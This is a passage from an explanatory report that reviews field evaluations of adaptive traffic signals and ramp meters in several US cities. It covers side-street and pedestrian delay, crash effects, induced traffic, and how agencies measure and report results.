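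The city wanted smooth traffic in both directions on Power Road, and the researchers concluded that SCATS did not achieve this. In one passage they write that southbound drivers gained at the expense of northbound drivers, and in another they write the reverse. They based their conclusion partly on the buffer index, which is the extra time a driver must allow to be nearly sure of arriving on time, divided by the average trip time. Under SCATS, the northbound index fell from 1.0 to 0.3 in the evening, and the southbound index rose from 0.4 to 0.8 at midday. But test drivers made only about three runs per route in each two-hour period, and they drove in the morning peak only on Fridays. Each figure is based on a dozen runs or fewer, so one slow trip can determine the result.

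Data from the signals showed more clearly how SCATS used the green time. On Saturdays at Power Road and Southern Avenue, cars filled more of the left-turn green under the timed plan than under SCATS. SCATS relieved the left turns by lengthening the cycle and taking a little green from the main movements, which FHWA counts as a success for access equity. A test car driving straight through would record only the loss to through traffic, so the average travel times may miss a small benefit to drivers turning left, which nobody converted into seconds of delay.

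Vehicle counts on Power Road also favoured SCATS. At one counter, 3,000 northbound vehicles took less time to pass under SCATS, whatever time the count started. The advantage was largest later in the day, when traffic was light. On an uncongested road, the time depends mainly on how many people are driving, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Champaign: losses on both streets

In spring 2015 the Illinois Department of Transportation began installing SynchroGreen at six junctions on Neil Street in Champaign. Benekohal, Jeon and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, compared traffic in 2015 with traffic in 2013, before the installation, and then compared traffic with the system off and on. The department switched the system off in December 2016 so that the vendor could retune it, and switched it back on in April 2017. The researchers filmed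 traffic under the timed plan in February and March and under SynchroGreen in April.

The researchers measured volume, delay and queue length for each lane group, meaning the lanes that serve one movement on one approach. Counting each lane group separately in the morning, noon and evening peaks gives 56 cases from five of the junctions. They combined the three measurements to rate each case as improved, unchanged or worse.

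In 2017, three cases (5%) improved under SynchroGreen, 18 (32%) did not change and 35 (63%) got worse. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because at the researchers' level of confidence it would produce about five significant changes among the 56 cases, in both directions. Heavier traffic is not the main explanation either, since volume fell in 21% of cases and rose in only 7%.

Drivers on the main street did not gain from the side streets' losses. Northbound trips along Neil Street took 45 seconds longer in the morning peak, and southbound trips took 52 seconds longer in the evening peak. These are the busier directions, which the signals were supposed to favour. Sorting the researchers' ratings by street gives the same picture:

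| | Cases | Improved in 2015 | Worse in 2015 | Improved in 2017 | Worse in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | 30 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 19 |
| Side streets | 26 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

In 2015 the side streets did better than the main street, Neil Street. Benekohal and colleagues describe this as a compromise, in which gains on side streets tended to come with losses or no change on Neil Street. By 2017 there was no such compromise, as about 60% of cases were worse on both the side streets and Neil Street.

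#### Unused green time

Kirby Avenue, one of the side streets, shows how both streets can end up worse off. In the evening peak, between 40% and 62% of its green periods ended before the queue had cleared. Neil Street had unused green time during the same peak, but SynchroGreen did not transfer it to Kirby Avenue. At a typical saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane, ten more seconds of green would have released about five more cars from each lane on Kirby Avenue.

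When a country singer's concert on the university campus caused a surge in traffic on Kirby Avenue, SynchroGreen again failed to reassign the spare green time. The system was required to respond to sudden increases in traffic on a side street.

This failure differs from a displaced cost because the local metric on Neil Street got worse, which an ordinary test-drive study would have detected. Measuring the side streets was still useful because it showed where green time was being wasted.

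The researchers looked for causes in each of the 35 cases. In 20, they found at least one possible contributor, such as more cars stopping, cars arriving at a bad moment in the cycle, changes in signal timing, or SynchroGreen miscounting the traffic. They found no reasonable explanation for the other 15.

The state switched SynchroGreen off permanently on 5 May 2017. The week before, state and city engineers had watched it make adjustments they could not explain and hold up traffic on Kirby Avenue and Windsor Road when Neil Street was nearly empty. According to Benekohal and colleagues, the department acted mainly because it was unsure about maintenance and about what the system would do if part or all of it failed. They add that the timed plan was hard to beat because it was already close to the best that a conventional system could achieve.

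#### Why the first year looked better

The 2015 evaluation had been more favourable. It covered 83 cases, including an off-peak hour that the researchers left out in 2017. Of those cases, 41% improved, 30% did not change and 29% got worse. *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Benekohal, Garshasebi and colleagues, 2018) contains an earlier version of the analysis, in which 51% improved, but the researchers later revised that figure.

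Of the 56 cases that both evaluations cover, 23 (also 41%) improved in 2015 and 18 got worse, so the larger set of cases does not explain the difference.

The researchers' rating method explains some of the difference between the 2015 and 2017 results. In 2015 delay fell significantly in only 11% of the 83 cases and rose in 17%. Queues became significantly shorter in 18% of the 63 cases with queue data. Even if these groups didn't overlap, only about 20 cases had a shorter delay or queue, but 34 were rated "improved". The other 14 or more probably got that rating because they carried more traffic without longer delays, since volume had risen in a third of the cases since 2013. That is a real achievement, but volumes seldom rose in 2017, so SynchroGreen had few chances to repeat it.

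On delay alone, the adaptive system's results still worsened. The share of cases with significantly longer delay rose from 17% in 2015 to 56% in 2017. The baselines differ, so part of this change could reflect a better timed plan in 2017 than in 2013. But the vendor had also retuned SynchroGreen in the meantime, so the adaptive system would be expected to improve too.

Most first-year improvements in individual lane groups did not last. Of the 23 cases that had improved in 2015, 13 were worse than the timed plan in 2017 and only three were still better. Early failures were more persistent, as 16 of the 18 cases that had got worse in 2015 were worse again in 2017. A city that evaluated SynchroGreen only in its first year could reasonably have kept it.

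### Omaha: a slower main street

Omaha, Nebraska, introduced adaptive control from Intelight in June 2019. *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (Sharma, Poddar and colleagues, 2021) covers nine signals on Dodge Street and 22 on 84th Street. For the first comparison, test drivers drove Dodge Street under the timed plan on a Tuesday and under adaptive control the next day. The first version of adaptive control brought no improvement, and Intelight adjusted it.

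The second version started in January 2020. The city switched it off for the first week of February and on again on the 10th, and drivers timed trips along Dodge Street on the Tuesday and Wednesday of both weeks. This kept the season and the days of the week the same, but the system had been back on for only a day or two when the second round began. The researchers also used hourly travel times from Bluetooth readers.

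The second version did slightly better than the first, but travel times were still longer than under the timed plan, usually by less than 10%. The system performed worst when there was more traffic than the junctions could clear, and the city stopped using it on Dodge Street in the evening peak. As in Champaign, a conventional study of the main road could have found the failure.

Sharma and colleagues give conflicting accounts of side-street delay. They write in their abstract that adaptive control increased it in most scenarios, but in their executive summary that the second version reduced it at most junctions in peak periods. They conclude in the same summary that delay was worse on both main and side streets for most times of day under normal traffic.

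These statements can all be true if the side streets gained only in peak hours under the second version. Losses at other times of day, and under the first version, could then make up most of the scenarios. The road may matter too, because conditions got worse at most junctions on 84th Street. The researchers attribute the peak-hour gain to shorter cycles, which is plausible because side-street drivers wait longer when cycles are longer. On this interpretation, some side-street drivers gained in the busiest hours while main-street trips got slower.

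The side-street figures are also estimates. The researchers used detectors at the stop line, which register when a car leaves but not when it arrived. To estimate each car's wait, they assumed that cars join the queue at an even rate from the start of red until the queue clears. The method can cover every cycle between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m., far more than a human observer could. It is less reliable where a nearby signal releases cars in bunches. The researchers applied it only to cars going straight.

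Nebraska's lockdown in March 2020 cut the trial short, but it also tested the adaptive system with a sharp drop in traffic, and the system responded by shortening its cycles. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the system can adjust to unusual conditions but cannot outperform a good timed plan when traffic follows its usual pattern. The concert in Champaign is a reason not to assume that other products can adjust to unusual conditions too. A concert is probably harder to handle than a lockdown, because it overloads one approach for an hour rather than reducing traffic everywhere for weeks.

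### Jacksonville: a faster road with a longer queue at its entrance

InSync did much better in Jacksonville, Florida, on a 4.1-mile route with 14 signals that leads to a naval station. *Evaluation of Arterial Corridor Improvements and Traffic Management Plans in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) uses data collected over two days in March 2019 with the system on and two days in April with it off. The researchers had planned to measure the old signals first, but project delays reversed the order.

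Average southbound travel time was 12.9 minutes with the system off and 10.2 minutes with it on, a reduction of 21%. The northbound average fell from 9.0 minutes to 8.6, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The southbound gain came mainly from three signals. At Plaza Road in the evening peak, the average delay to southbound test cars fell from 138 seconds to zero. At Mazama Road it fell from 99 seconds to zero, and at Fairway Villas Drive a midday delay of 136 seconds fell to zero.

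An average wait of more than two minutes at one signal on the main road suggests that the old timings served southbound traffic badly. An engineer might have removed part of that delay by correcting a few offsets, at much lower cost. FHWA's researchers consider the quality of the old timings the largest source of uncertainty about the benefits of adaptive control. Adaptive signals performed worse than the good timed plans in Champaign and Omaha, but the old timings in Jacksonville left InSync more room for improvement.

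The gain came with longer queues at the northern end of the route. The researchers counted the longest queue in each cycle at two busy junctions. At Wonderwood Drive, where southbound drivers enter the route, the southbound queue in the evening peak grew by about seven cars per lane. During one 15-minute period, one of these lanes was full on average. With the system off, neither lane had been even half full in any 15-minute period.

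Elefteriadou and colleagues suggest that InSync held cars at this first signal to form groups for the green wave. Hutton and colleagues described a similar metering signal on Route 291 in Lee's Summit. Drivers who wait there may make up the time further along, but those who leave the route after one or two junctions may not.

At the other junction, with the highway SR-A1A, evening queues became shorter. Added up across all lanes, the longest queues grew by about 24 cars at Wonderwood Drive and shrank by about 25 at SR-A1A. Changes in the longest queues do not convert directly into delay, but they suggest that, at the two junctions where anyone counted queues, InSync mainly moved them from one to the other.

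Total delay on the route probably still fell, because southbound drivers saved so much time elsewhere. But the researchers did not count side-street queues at the other 12 signals, including the three that produced most of the saving. Removing a two-minute wait at Plaza Road may have made other drivers there wait longer if InSync did it by giving southbound traffic more green, but perhaps not if it only changed the offset.

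Elefteriadou and colleagues conclude that the road carried about the same number of vehicles in both periods, but the headings above their vehicle counts give dates in 2016 and 2017, well before InSync started. The dates may be left over from another study. If they are correct, the counts cannot confirm that traffic was similar during the trial.

Together, the four cities tested fewer than 60 signals, and only for short periods. Jacksonville's comparison used four days of data, and Omaha's second lasted two weeks. In Champaign, drivers had almost four months to get used to the timed plan, but the researchers filmed them within a month of SynchroGreen's return. None of these trials could show whether people would eventually choose different routes, travel at different times or drive more.

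### Minnesota switches off its ramp meters

In autumn 2000 Minnesota ran a much larger trial, which tested ramp meters instead of adaptive signals at junctions. A ramp meter is a signal on a motorway entrance that lets cars join one or two at a time to keep traffic on the motorway moving. It works like perimeter control, but protects a motorway instead of a town centre. Drivers had complained about the waits, and the state legislature ordered the transportation department to switch off all the meters in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, roughly 430 of them. They stayed off from mid-October until early December. The consultancy Cambridge Systematics compared those weeks with the weeks before and published its evaluation in 2001.

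Without meters, motorway traffic volumes fell by 9% on average, and the number of vehicles getting through in peak conditions fell by 14%. Peak-period crashes on the motorways and ramps rose by 26% after seasonal adjustment. The consultants found no significant change in volume on the parallel roads they monitored, so it is unclear where the missing traffic went. Some drivers may have used smaller roads, travelled at other times or stayed at home.

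With the meters off, drivers no longer waited on the ramps, but slower motorway traffic added slightly more time to their trips than they saved on the ramps. The consultants estimated that metering saved a net total of about 25,000 hours of travel time a year across the region, or only about 100 hours per working day. The waits on the ramps therefore offset nearly all the time that metering saved on the motorway.

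The case for metering depended more on other benefits. Trips became more predictable, and the consultants estimated that this avoided 2.6 million hours of unexpected delay each year. There were also fewer crashes. But cars used an extra 5.5 million gallons of fuel a year because they waited on ramps and accelerated from a standstill.

This trial had a single off period, so a change in the weather or the season could have affected the results. The trial lasted long enough for some drivers to adjust their routes and departure times, which the trials of adaptive signals hardly allowed. It was too short for people to move house or change jobs because of traffic.

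Minnesota had imposed the waits openly, and drivers could see where they were losing time. The trial's estimated saving gave the state a reason to keep the meters but did not show how long any one driver should have to wait. The department switched the meters back on at fewer ramps and for shorter hours. It later set a maximum wait of four minutes at ordinary ramps and two minutes at ramps between motorways.

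Under such a limit, the controller has to release cars faster as their waits approach the maximum, even if the motorway is filling up. The state gives up some motorway performance to protect the drivers who wait longest. A limit does not always require this sacrifice. On Kirby Avenue in Champaign, a maximum wait could have forced SynchroGreen to use green time that Neil Street did not need.

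## Pedestrians, crashes and later growth in traffic

Measuring delay in vehicle-hours leaves out pedestrians and crashes, and counts a full bus as one vehicle. A measurement taken in the first few months also misses any traffic that a faster road attracts later.

### Waiting to cross

A pedestrian can start crossing only while the walk signal shows, which is often a small part of the green. If the walk signal shows for $W$ seconds in a cycle of $C$ seconds and people arrive evenly, the average wait is

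$$\bar w = \frac{(C - W)^2}{2C}$$

by the same reasoning as for drivers at a red light, with the time outside the walk signal in place of the red.

In the earlier example, a side street has green for 30% of the cycle, or 24 seconds in an 80-second cycle. People crossing the main road alongside this traffic need 18 seconds, so the walk signal can show for 6 seconds. In a 120-second cycle the green lasts 36 seconds, but the engineer may leave the walk signal at 6. The table gives average waits in seconds, excluding any delay from queues of cars.

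| | 80-second cycle | 120-second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Driver on the side street | 20 | 29 |
| Pedestrian, automatic walk signal | 34 | 54 |
| Pedestrian, push button | 40 | 60 |

The longer cycle delays the driver by about 10 more seconds and the pedestrian by 20 more. The last row applies when nobody else has pressed the button and pressing it after the green has started has no effect until the next cycle. If the engineer instead set the walk signal to come on automatically and stay on for as long as the 36-second green allows, the pedestrian's average wait in the longer cycle would fall from 54 seconds to 43.

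In *How traffic signals favour cars and discourage walking* (The Conversation, 2018), transport researcher David Levinson estimates that pedestrians spend roughly 20% of their time waiting at junctions. He blames long cycles, push buttons and green waves timed for the speed of cars. A hundred people at a push button get the same walk signal as one person, and it comes no sooner. Adaptive control can put pedestrians at a further disadvantage, because it extends the green for cars it detects but usually does not detect pedestrians.

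Engineers use buttons so that main-road traffic isn't held up when nobody is crossing. Levinson gives the example of a side street where a car needs only 6 seconds of green and a pedestrian needs 18. An automatic walk signal would hold up main-road traffic for an extra 12 seconds in every cycle. This is a good argument at a crossing that people rarely use, but a weak one in a town centre.

The number of pedestrians also determines whether leaving them out changes the result of an evaluation. Suppose the longer cycle saves 6 seconds for each of 1,200 people an hour driving alone on the main road, or two hours in total. If each pedestrian waits 20 seconds longer, 360 pedestrians an hour would lose the same amount of time. Few suburban highways have that many, while a busy city crossing may have far more. But counting only the people who cross now can understate the effect on pedestrians. Levinson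 argues that waits at signals influence whether people walk at all, so a road may have few pedestrians partly because it is slow to cross.

#### What evaluators have measured

The timing algorithm in the version of InSync on Route 291 in Lee's Summit did not account for pedestrians. Pressing a crossing button overrode the algorithm and suspended the green wave at that signal until the person had crossed. Hutton and colleagues write that this treated pedestrians essentially as the old signals had. Any added delay therefore probably fell on drivers whose green wave was interrupted. The researchers did not count how many people crossed, so they could not tell how much the buttons affected the system's performance. A newer version of InSync includes pedestrian crossings in its calculations.

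Virginia chose the roads for its InSync pilot partly because of conflicts with pedestrians and buses. Fontaine and colleagues collected four kinds of traffic data there, but none was designed to time pedestrians or bus passengers.

In January 2018 the state transport agency cut the maximum signal cycle in the core of Sydney's business district from 110 seconds to 90. According to agency documents obtained by a campaign group and described in Better Streets' *Green Lights More Often*, pedestrian waits fell by up to 40% on some streets over three months of monitoring. With a 6-second walk signal, the formula above gives a fall of 20%, so something else, such as the length of the walk signal, probably also changed on the streets where waits fell most.

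Adaptive control can also help pedestrians if it counts them. At a junction near the ferry wharf in Manly, a Sydney suburb, the number of people waiting can rise from a dozen to more than a thousand within minutes. Thermal cameras there send crowd counts to SCATS, which makes walk signals longer or more frequent when the crowd surges. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports 34% fewer people stepping out on the flashing red signal. This figure comes from one unusual junction and measures risky crossings rather than waiting time, but shorter waits are a plausible cause.

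Such gains may come with more delay for drivers. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a paper on detecting slow pedestrians with cameras, cites an earlier study in which SCOOT improved pedestrian travel times by 30% and increased vehicle delay by 11%. One percentage can't be subtracted from the other, because the first covers whole trips on foot and the second covers only the delay to vehicles. Comparing the gain with the loss requires knowing how many people were in each group and how many seconds each person gained or lost.

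Al Asif and colleagues describe two ways to include pedestrians in max-pressure control. One controller tracks how long each crossing has been unavailable and must serve it before a set limit. In simulations, a shorter limit greatly reduced pedestrian delay, but fewer vehicles got through and those that did waited longer. The other controller adds the number of waiting pedestrians to the pressure calculation, so a crossing with a larger crowd is more likely to get the next green. Under this rule, a lone pedestrian could wait a long time, as cars on a minor road can under ordinary max-pressure control.

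Slavin, Feng and Figliozzi, in *An Evaluation of the Impacts of an Adaptive Coordinated Traffic Signal System*, compared bus travel times with and without SCATS on Powell Boulevard in Portland, Oregon, where the signals could also give buses priority. They found significant differences that depended greatly on the direction of travel and the time of day, a pattern that a single average for the road would have hidden.

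### Crashes

Crashes are so rare that a simple before-and-after count can mislead. A junction that averages eight crashes a year will have twelve in some years. If a city replaces the signals after one of those years, the next count will probably be lower even if the new signals have no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The empirical Bayes method reduces the problem by combining a junction's own record with the record of similar junctions. Fontaine and colleagues began with formulas that predict crashes from traffic volume. For a four-way junction in northern Virginia with 24,300 vehicles a day on the main road and 5,050 on the side road, the formula gives about 8.4 crashes a year, before adjustments for features such as turning lanes. They then estimated the junction's underlying crash count as

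$$N_{\text{expected}} = w\,N_{\text{predicted}} + (1 - w)\,N_{\text{observed}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + k\,N_{\text{predicted}}}$$

where $k$ measures how much similar junctions vary around the formula.

Suppose this junction had 60 crashes in the five years before installation. The formula predicts 42, and with $k$ at 0.65 that prediction gets only 3.5% of the weight, so the estimate is 59.4. With one year of data, the prediction would get about 16% of the weight, because a single year's count is a less reliable guide to the junction. The estimate is then adjusted for the length of the later period and any change in traffic. For one year with the same traffic, the expected number is 11.9 crashes. If ten occur, the ratio is 0.84. Such a ratio, calculated over all the junctions with a small statistical correction, is called a crash modification factor.

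#### Virginia and Champaign

At 47 junctions in the Virginia pilot, the factor for all crashes was 0.83 (standard error 0.05), a 17% reduction. This amounts to about 80 fewer crashes than the method predicted for the one or two years after installation. The factor for crashes that killed or injured someone was 0.92 (standard error 0.08), so that 8% reduction could easily be due to chance.

A study that measured only delay would miss a benefit this large, though the cause of the benefit is unclear. The researchers had expected fewer stops to prevent rear-end crashes in particular, but the share of crashes that were rear-end rose from 51% to 58%, a change that was not statistically significant. They suggest that drivers may have become less attentive when they stopped less often, or that signals that skip phases or change their order may have surprised drivers.

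The method Fontaine and colleagues describe adjusts for traffic volume, but the earlier data go back as far as 2006. If crashes were falling across the state for other reasons, such as safer cars, some of that fall could appear in the estimate as an effect of the signals. The number of junctions in the sample is also uncertain, since their split by traffic volume adds up to 55 instead of 47.

Police in Lee's Summit had planned a campaign against red-light running on Route 291 because of crashes at its junctions. Soon after InSync started, officers found so few offenders that they dropped the campaign. A police captain believed that crashes had also fallen, but Hutton and colleagues did not analyse crashes.

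Champaign's result is more surprising because SynchroGreen made traffic slower there. Using crash data from the three years before installation and the year and a half after, Benekohal and colleagues estimated a factor of 0.67 for multi-vehicle fatal and injury crashes at four-way junctions, which was significant at the 85% confidence level but not at 95%. If SynchroGreen had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. The researchers say the figure "clearly indicated a decreasing trend", which is too strong for a result from so few junctions. They found no reduction in total crashes.

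They suggest that slower traffic may have contributed to the safety benefit. Southbound speeds in the evening peak were 6.1 miles an hour lower under SynchroGreen than under the timed plan. These slower trips counted against the system, but they may partly explain the reduction in injuries, if that reduction is real. The factor would not include a crash in which a single car hit a pedestrian, so it can't be used to judge whether crossing the road became safer.

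#### Later studies

Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent effects. Avelar et al. (2021), in *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, estimated a 13.3% reduction in total crashes in Virginia. They found no clear change in Florida and Texas, except that rear-end crashes there fell by 44%.

*Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Kitali, 2025) followed 42 Florida junctions with InSync or SynchroGreen for two to five years after installation. It improves on the Virginia design by basing its prediction formula on 47 similar junctions without adaptive signals in the same counties. Total crashes were 5.2% below the prediction, and rear-end crashes were 12.2% below. On roads with more than 44,000 vehicles a day, total crashes were 16.4% lower, while quieter roads showed no change. The Virginia researchers also found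 a clear reduction only on their busier roads.

For the junctions with longer follow-up, the reduction in total crashes was only 1.9%, compared with 5.2% overall. The benefit may fade, the junctions that switched earlier may differ from the rest, or the gap could be due to chance. Kitali gives standard errors of less than half a percentage point, which seem too small. The sample's averages imply about 2,600 crashes after installation, and a count of that size varies by about 2% through chance. With a more realistic margin of error, the overall reduction would still be fairly clear, but the 1.9% reduction would not.

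Before adjustment, average crashes at the adaptive junctions fell 39%, from 33 a year to 20, while crashes at the comparison junctions rose slightly. Under the model, the signals account for only a small part of that drop. Kitali does not explain the rest, so the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller than 5%.

FHWA reports that the economic evaluation in the study by Avelar and colleagues found a benefit of about $65 for every dollar spent if crashes fall by 13.3%, as in Virginia, and about $25 if they do not fall at all. In the first case, an evaluation that left out crash prevention would miss three-fifths of the total benefit.

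#### Could the crashes have moved?

Fontaine and colleagues counted only crashes within 250 feet of a junction. They therefore left out any crashes on parallel streets, and any that happened farther along the road when drivers sped up between signals.

Longer queues could cause the same error. At 7.5 metres per car, a queue of about ten cars fills 250 feet. If a longer red light extends a side-street queue past 250 feet, a crash at the back of the queue is no longer a junction crash under this definition. This is possible in Virginia, because side-street delay rose at most of the junctions where observers measured it, but the crash data cannot confirm it.

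*Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control* criticizes earlier safety studies for often neglecting effects along the corridor and changes over time. Testing for displaced crashes would require counting crashes between the junctions and on nearby streets, then comparing them with crashes on similar roads elsewhere. No one has yet done this for the Virginia roads, so the 17% reduction at the junctions may not extend to the area around them.

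### When a faster road attracts more traffic

A faster road attracts additional travel, called induced traffic, which offsets part of the time saved and burns more fuel. Economists describe this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in travel for each 1% change in travel time. With an elasticity of −0.2, cutting travel time by 10% increases travel by about 2%. The minus sign means only that travel rises when travel time falls, so the figures below omit it.

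FHWA's researchers call traffic that only switches from a parallel road "apparent induced demand." To separate it from new travel, an evaluator has to count traffic over an area that includes both roads.

Estimates of the elasticity differ widely. FHWA's *Travel and Emissions Impacts of Highway Operations Strategies* includes an estimate of 0.225, from a travel model, for people driving alone in the morning peak. AASHTO's *Induced Demand from Operational Efficiency, and the Impact on GHG Emissions*, a 2010 research proposal from the association of US state highway agencies, gives long-term estimates of 0.4 to 1.0 for added road capacity. It describes the effect of operational improvements, which include better signals, as "not well known".

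FHWA's researchers think many older estimates of the traffic generated by wider roads are too high. Governments tend to widen roads where they already expect growth, so studies may count some traffic that would have come anyway as an effect of the widening. The researchers also offer the reasonable hypothesis that peak-hour trips respond less than others because most are trips to work.

#### How much of the gain disappears

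FHWA tested the effect in a computer model of El Camino Real, a main road near San Francisco with 15 signals on 3.24 miles. The researchers optimized the timed plan for existing traffic, then kept those timings and added 3%, 5% or 10% to the traffic going straight along the road. The first two rows below are their figures for the morning peak hour, and the other three are calculated from them.

| | Old timings | New timings | 3% more traffic | 5% more traffic | 10% more traffic |
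|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-road travel time (s) | 691 | 589 | 596 | 601 | 617 |
| Fuel, all traffic (gallons) | 699 | 614 | 632 | 644 | 677 |
| Share of time saving lost | | | 7% | 12% | 27% |
| Share of fuel saving lost | | | 21% | 35% | 74% |
| Elasticity that would produce this growth | | | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

The last row allows for the extra traffic slowing the road again. With 10% more traffic, for example, travel time is still 10.7% below its original level, so the ratio is 10 divided by 10.7, or 0.93.

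As traffic grows, fuel savings shrink much faster than time savings, because each new trip slows existing drivers only slightly but adds all of its own fuel use to the total. At the low elasticity from the travel model, over 90% of the time saving and nearly 80% of the fuel saving remain. Near the top of the long-term range, about three-quarters of the time saving remains, but only a quarter of the fuel saving. A city that installs adaptive signals mainly to cut emissions has more reason to worry about induced traffic than one that wants faster trips.

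These figures probably overstate the growth for a given elasticity, because they use travel time on the road itself, while people decide whether to travel based on the whole trip. A driver who saves 1.7 minutes on a 30-minute trip saves under 6%, so even an elasticity of 1.0 implies less than 6% more travel. The figures also come from retiming a timed plan, which the researchers used to represent better signal control in general, including adaptive systems.

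#### What the new trips are worth

Induced traffic brings benefits as well as losses, because people make the extra trips for a reason. A faster road might let someone take a better job or visit a friend more often. FHWA's researchers value the benefit to each new driver at about half the benefit to an existing one, because new drivers' gains vary. They range from nearly the full time saving, for people who were almost willing to make the trip before, to almost nothing, for people who find it barely worthwhile even now.

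If El Camino Real originally had 1,000 drivers and traffic grew by 3%, the 30 new drivers would each gain the equivalent of about 47 seconds, or 0.4 hours in total. They would also slow each of the original drivers by 7 seconds, or 1.9 hours in total, so the original drivers would lose more than the new ones gained. The new trips would also add pollution and noise. These harms are small compared with the 28 hours that the new timings saved the original drivers before traffic grew, so the improvement is still clearly worth having.

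#### Modelled growth and observed growth

The El Camino Real test covers one road and leaves out longer-term changes, such as people buying cars or moving house because driving has become easier. FHWA's researchers modelled these changes for the San Francisco Bay Area by linking a regional travel model with a model of where people live and work. FHWA reports that operations strategies, such as ramp metering and faster clearance of crashes, increased total driving in proportion to the time they saved. Depending on the strategy, regional carbon dioxide emissions fell by as much as 1.5% or rose by as much as 1.0%. In separate simulations of a San Diego motorway corridor with no growth in traffic, emissions fell by 2% to 9%.

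The researchers did not observe this growth on real roads. In Atlanta, they used traffic sensors to compare roads before and after ramp meters and quicker responses to incidents were introduced, with other road sections as controls. Ramp metering had no appreciable effect on travel time at several places. Where trips became faster, the researchers found no discernible increase in driving over more than a year.

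This is reassuring about large short-term effects but a weak test of small ones. If travel time fell by 5% and the elasticity was 0.2, traffic would grow by only 1%, which a change in fuel prices or the local economy could easily hide. The study also ended too soon to detect effects of new housing. FHWA recommends that future evaluations last at least a year, and perhaps two, so changes in demand have time to appear.

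Some field studies have followed adaptive signals for that long, though not to measure induced traffic. Kitali's Florida data cover crashes for up to five years after installation. The Champaign researchers returned after two years to compare SynchroGreen with the timed plan.

Virginia has some evidence on both speed and traffic volume. Fontaine and colleagues used commercial travel-time data from six of the pilot roads, with later measurements taken two to thirteen months after installation. On weekdays, the slowest trips (those at the 95th percentile) had become about 6% shorter at midday and 7% shorter in the afternoon. These gains had therefore not disappeared within months, although the data cover only the main roads.

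At the junctions in the Virginia crash study, average daily traffic on the main roads was 24,306 vehicles before installation and 24,470 in the one or two years after it, an increase of less than 1%. The later average gives extra weight to the roads with two years of data, and there are no comparison roads to show how traffic would have changed under the old signals. These limits probably wouldn't hide growth of 10%, but they could hide growth of 2% or 3%, which is closer to what the travel model predicts.

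## What agencies and vendors measure and report

An agency decides what counts as success when it chooses what to measure, and cost limits the choice. A main road with five crossing streets has 12 entry and exit points and 132 possible trips between them. An end-to-end study covers two of those trips, one in each direction. Timing more routes is expensive because each test car has traditionally needed a driver and a passenger. In its 2013 review of evaluation practice, FHWA found that project budgets limited how much data evaluators collected. End-to-end travel time also suits many suburban agencies, which buy adaptive signals to smooth traffic on the main road.

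Bluetooth readers have made long studies cheaper, but they can't count stops, and they time only the vehicles that pass both readers. The recorded time can also leave out part of the delay, because a reader may first detect a car after it has left the first junction, or detect it at the far end before it has joined the last queue.

Test drives can also miss delay. Suppose an adaptive system holds drivers at the first signal for an extra 40 seconds to group them, then saves them 60 seconds on the rest of the road. The drivers save 20 seconds overall, but a test car that starts just past the first signal records a saving of 60. FHWA therefore advises evaluators to start each run upstream of the first queue and to vary the starting times, so that some runs meet a red light and others a green one.

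The usual method can also understate the benefits of adaptive control. Fehon and Peters, whose 2010 work FHWA cites, argue that comparing average travel times misses the systems' main advantage, which is that they respond to unusual traffic. A few test drives on ordinary days are unlikely to capture this benefit.

### Baselines and percentages

Some reports of very large gains, such as 90% fewer stops, compare an adaptive system with badly configured or outdated timings. According to FHWA, evaluators have sometimes intentionally made the "before" case as poor as possible and sometimes as good as possible.

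Suppose a trip takes 400 seconds under old timings, 350 after an engineer retimes the signals, and 340 under adaptive control. The adaptive system cuts travel time by 15% compared with the old timings but by only 3% compared with the new ones. A city that wants to know whether its drivers will benefit needs the 15% figure. If it is choosing between an adaptive system and retiming, it needs the 3% figure as well. Installers also often find broken detectors or unsynchronized clocks, which a city can repair for a fraction of the price of an adaptive system.

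Outdated signal timings can be a fair baseline if a city rarely retimes its signals, because they are its realistic alternative to adaptive control. FHWA describes a three-year retiming cycle as common, and a fresh plan may need more changes within weeks or months. In a city that rarely retimes, adaptive control would save more each year as the old plan became less suitable. But evaluators overstate the benefit if they assume that the first year's saving will continue for the system's whole life when the city would have retimed the old signals in the meantime. FHWA advises evaluators to describe how good the old timings were and where they already worked well.

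Percentages add to the confusion. FHWA gives the example of a mile-long road where the average number of stops falls from 1 to 0.5, a 50% reduction. If stops rose from 0.5 to 1, the same difference would be a 100% increase. On a ten-mile road, a fall from 14 stops to 7 is also a 50% reduction, though the average driver avoids seven stops instead of half a stop.

The reported percentage also depends on whether the improvement is expressed as travel time or speed. If a trip takes half as long, travel time falls by 50% and average speed rises by 100%.

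On/off trials would solve some of these problems, but they meet political resistance. FHWA's reviewers say this is partly because an adaptive system costs a lot and, unlike a new road, gives the public little to look at. A trial might also show that the purchase made little difference, as in Mesa.

An agency can instead set targets before installation, though few have done so. Menlo Park, California, aimed to improve stops by 7% and travel time, average speed and side-street delay by 5% each. The system met these targets outside peak hours and largely met the lower targets set for the evening peak. Because the targets included side-street delay, speeding up the main road alone would not have met them.

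### What agencies reported in 2010

In Stevanovic's 2010 survey, 71% of agencies thought adaptive control outperformed conventional signals, according to a US Department of Transportation summary, and 73% would install the same system again, according to National Academies figures. Most agencies that evaluated their systems hired consultants, who mainly did before-and-after studies.

These answers are good evidence that agencies found the systems worth keeping, but weaker evidence about total delay. Agencies based their opinions partly on studies with the gaps described above. The survey also covered agencies that used adaptive control, so it may have missed some that had given it up. Agencies with more adaptive signals reported better experiences. The National Academies attribute this partly to the extra money, staff and vendor attention that large systems receive, but agencies may also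 expand the systems that work well.

Agencies asked what they would do differently said they wanted better evaluations before installation. The US Department of Transportation's *Be sure to conduct a detailed evaluation* (2012) notes that data on the old signals are often lacking. It also reports that some publicity campaigns brought more complaints, and suggests that promises of better traffic disappoint drivers who notice no improvement or meet new delays elsewhere. Few agencies surveyed the public, and about half of those surveys had favourable results.

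### What automated data have changed

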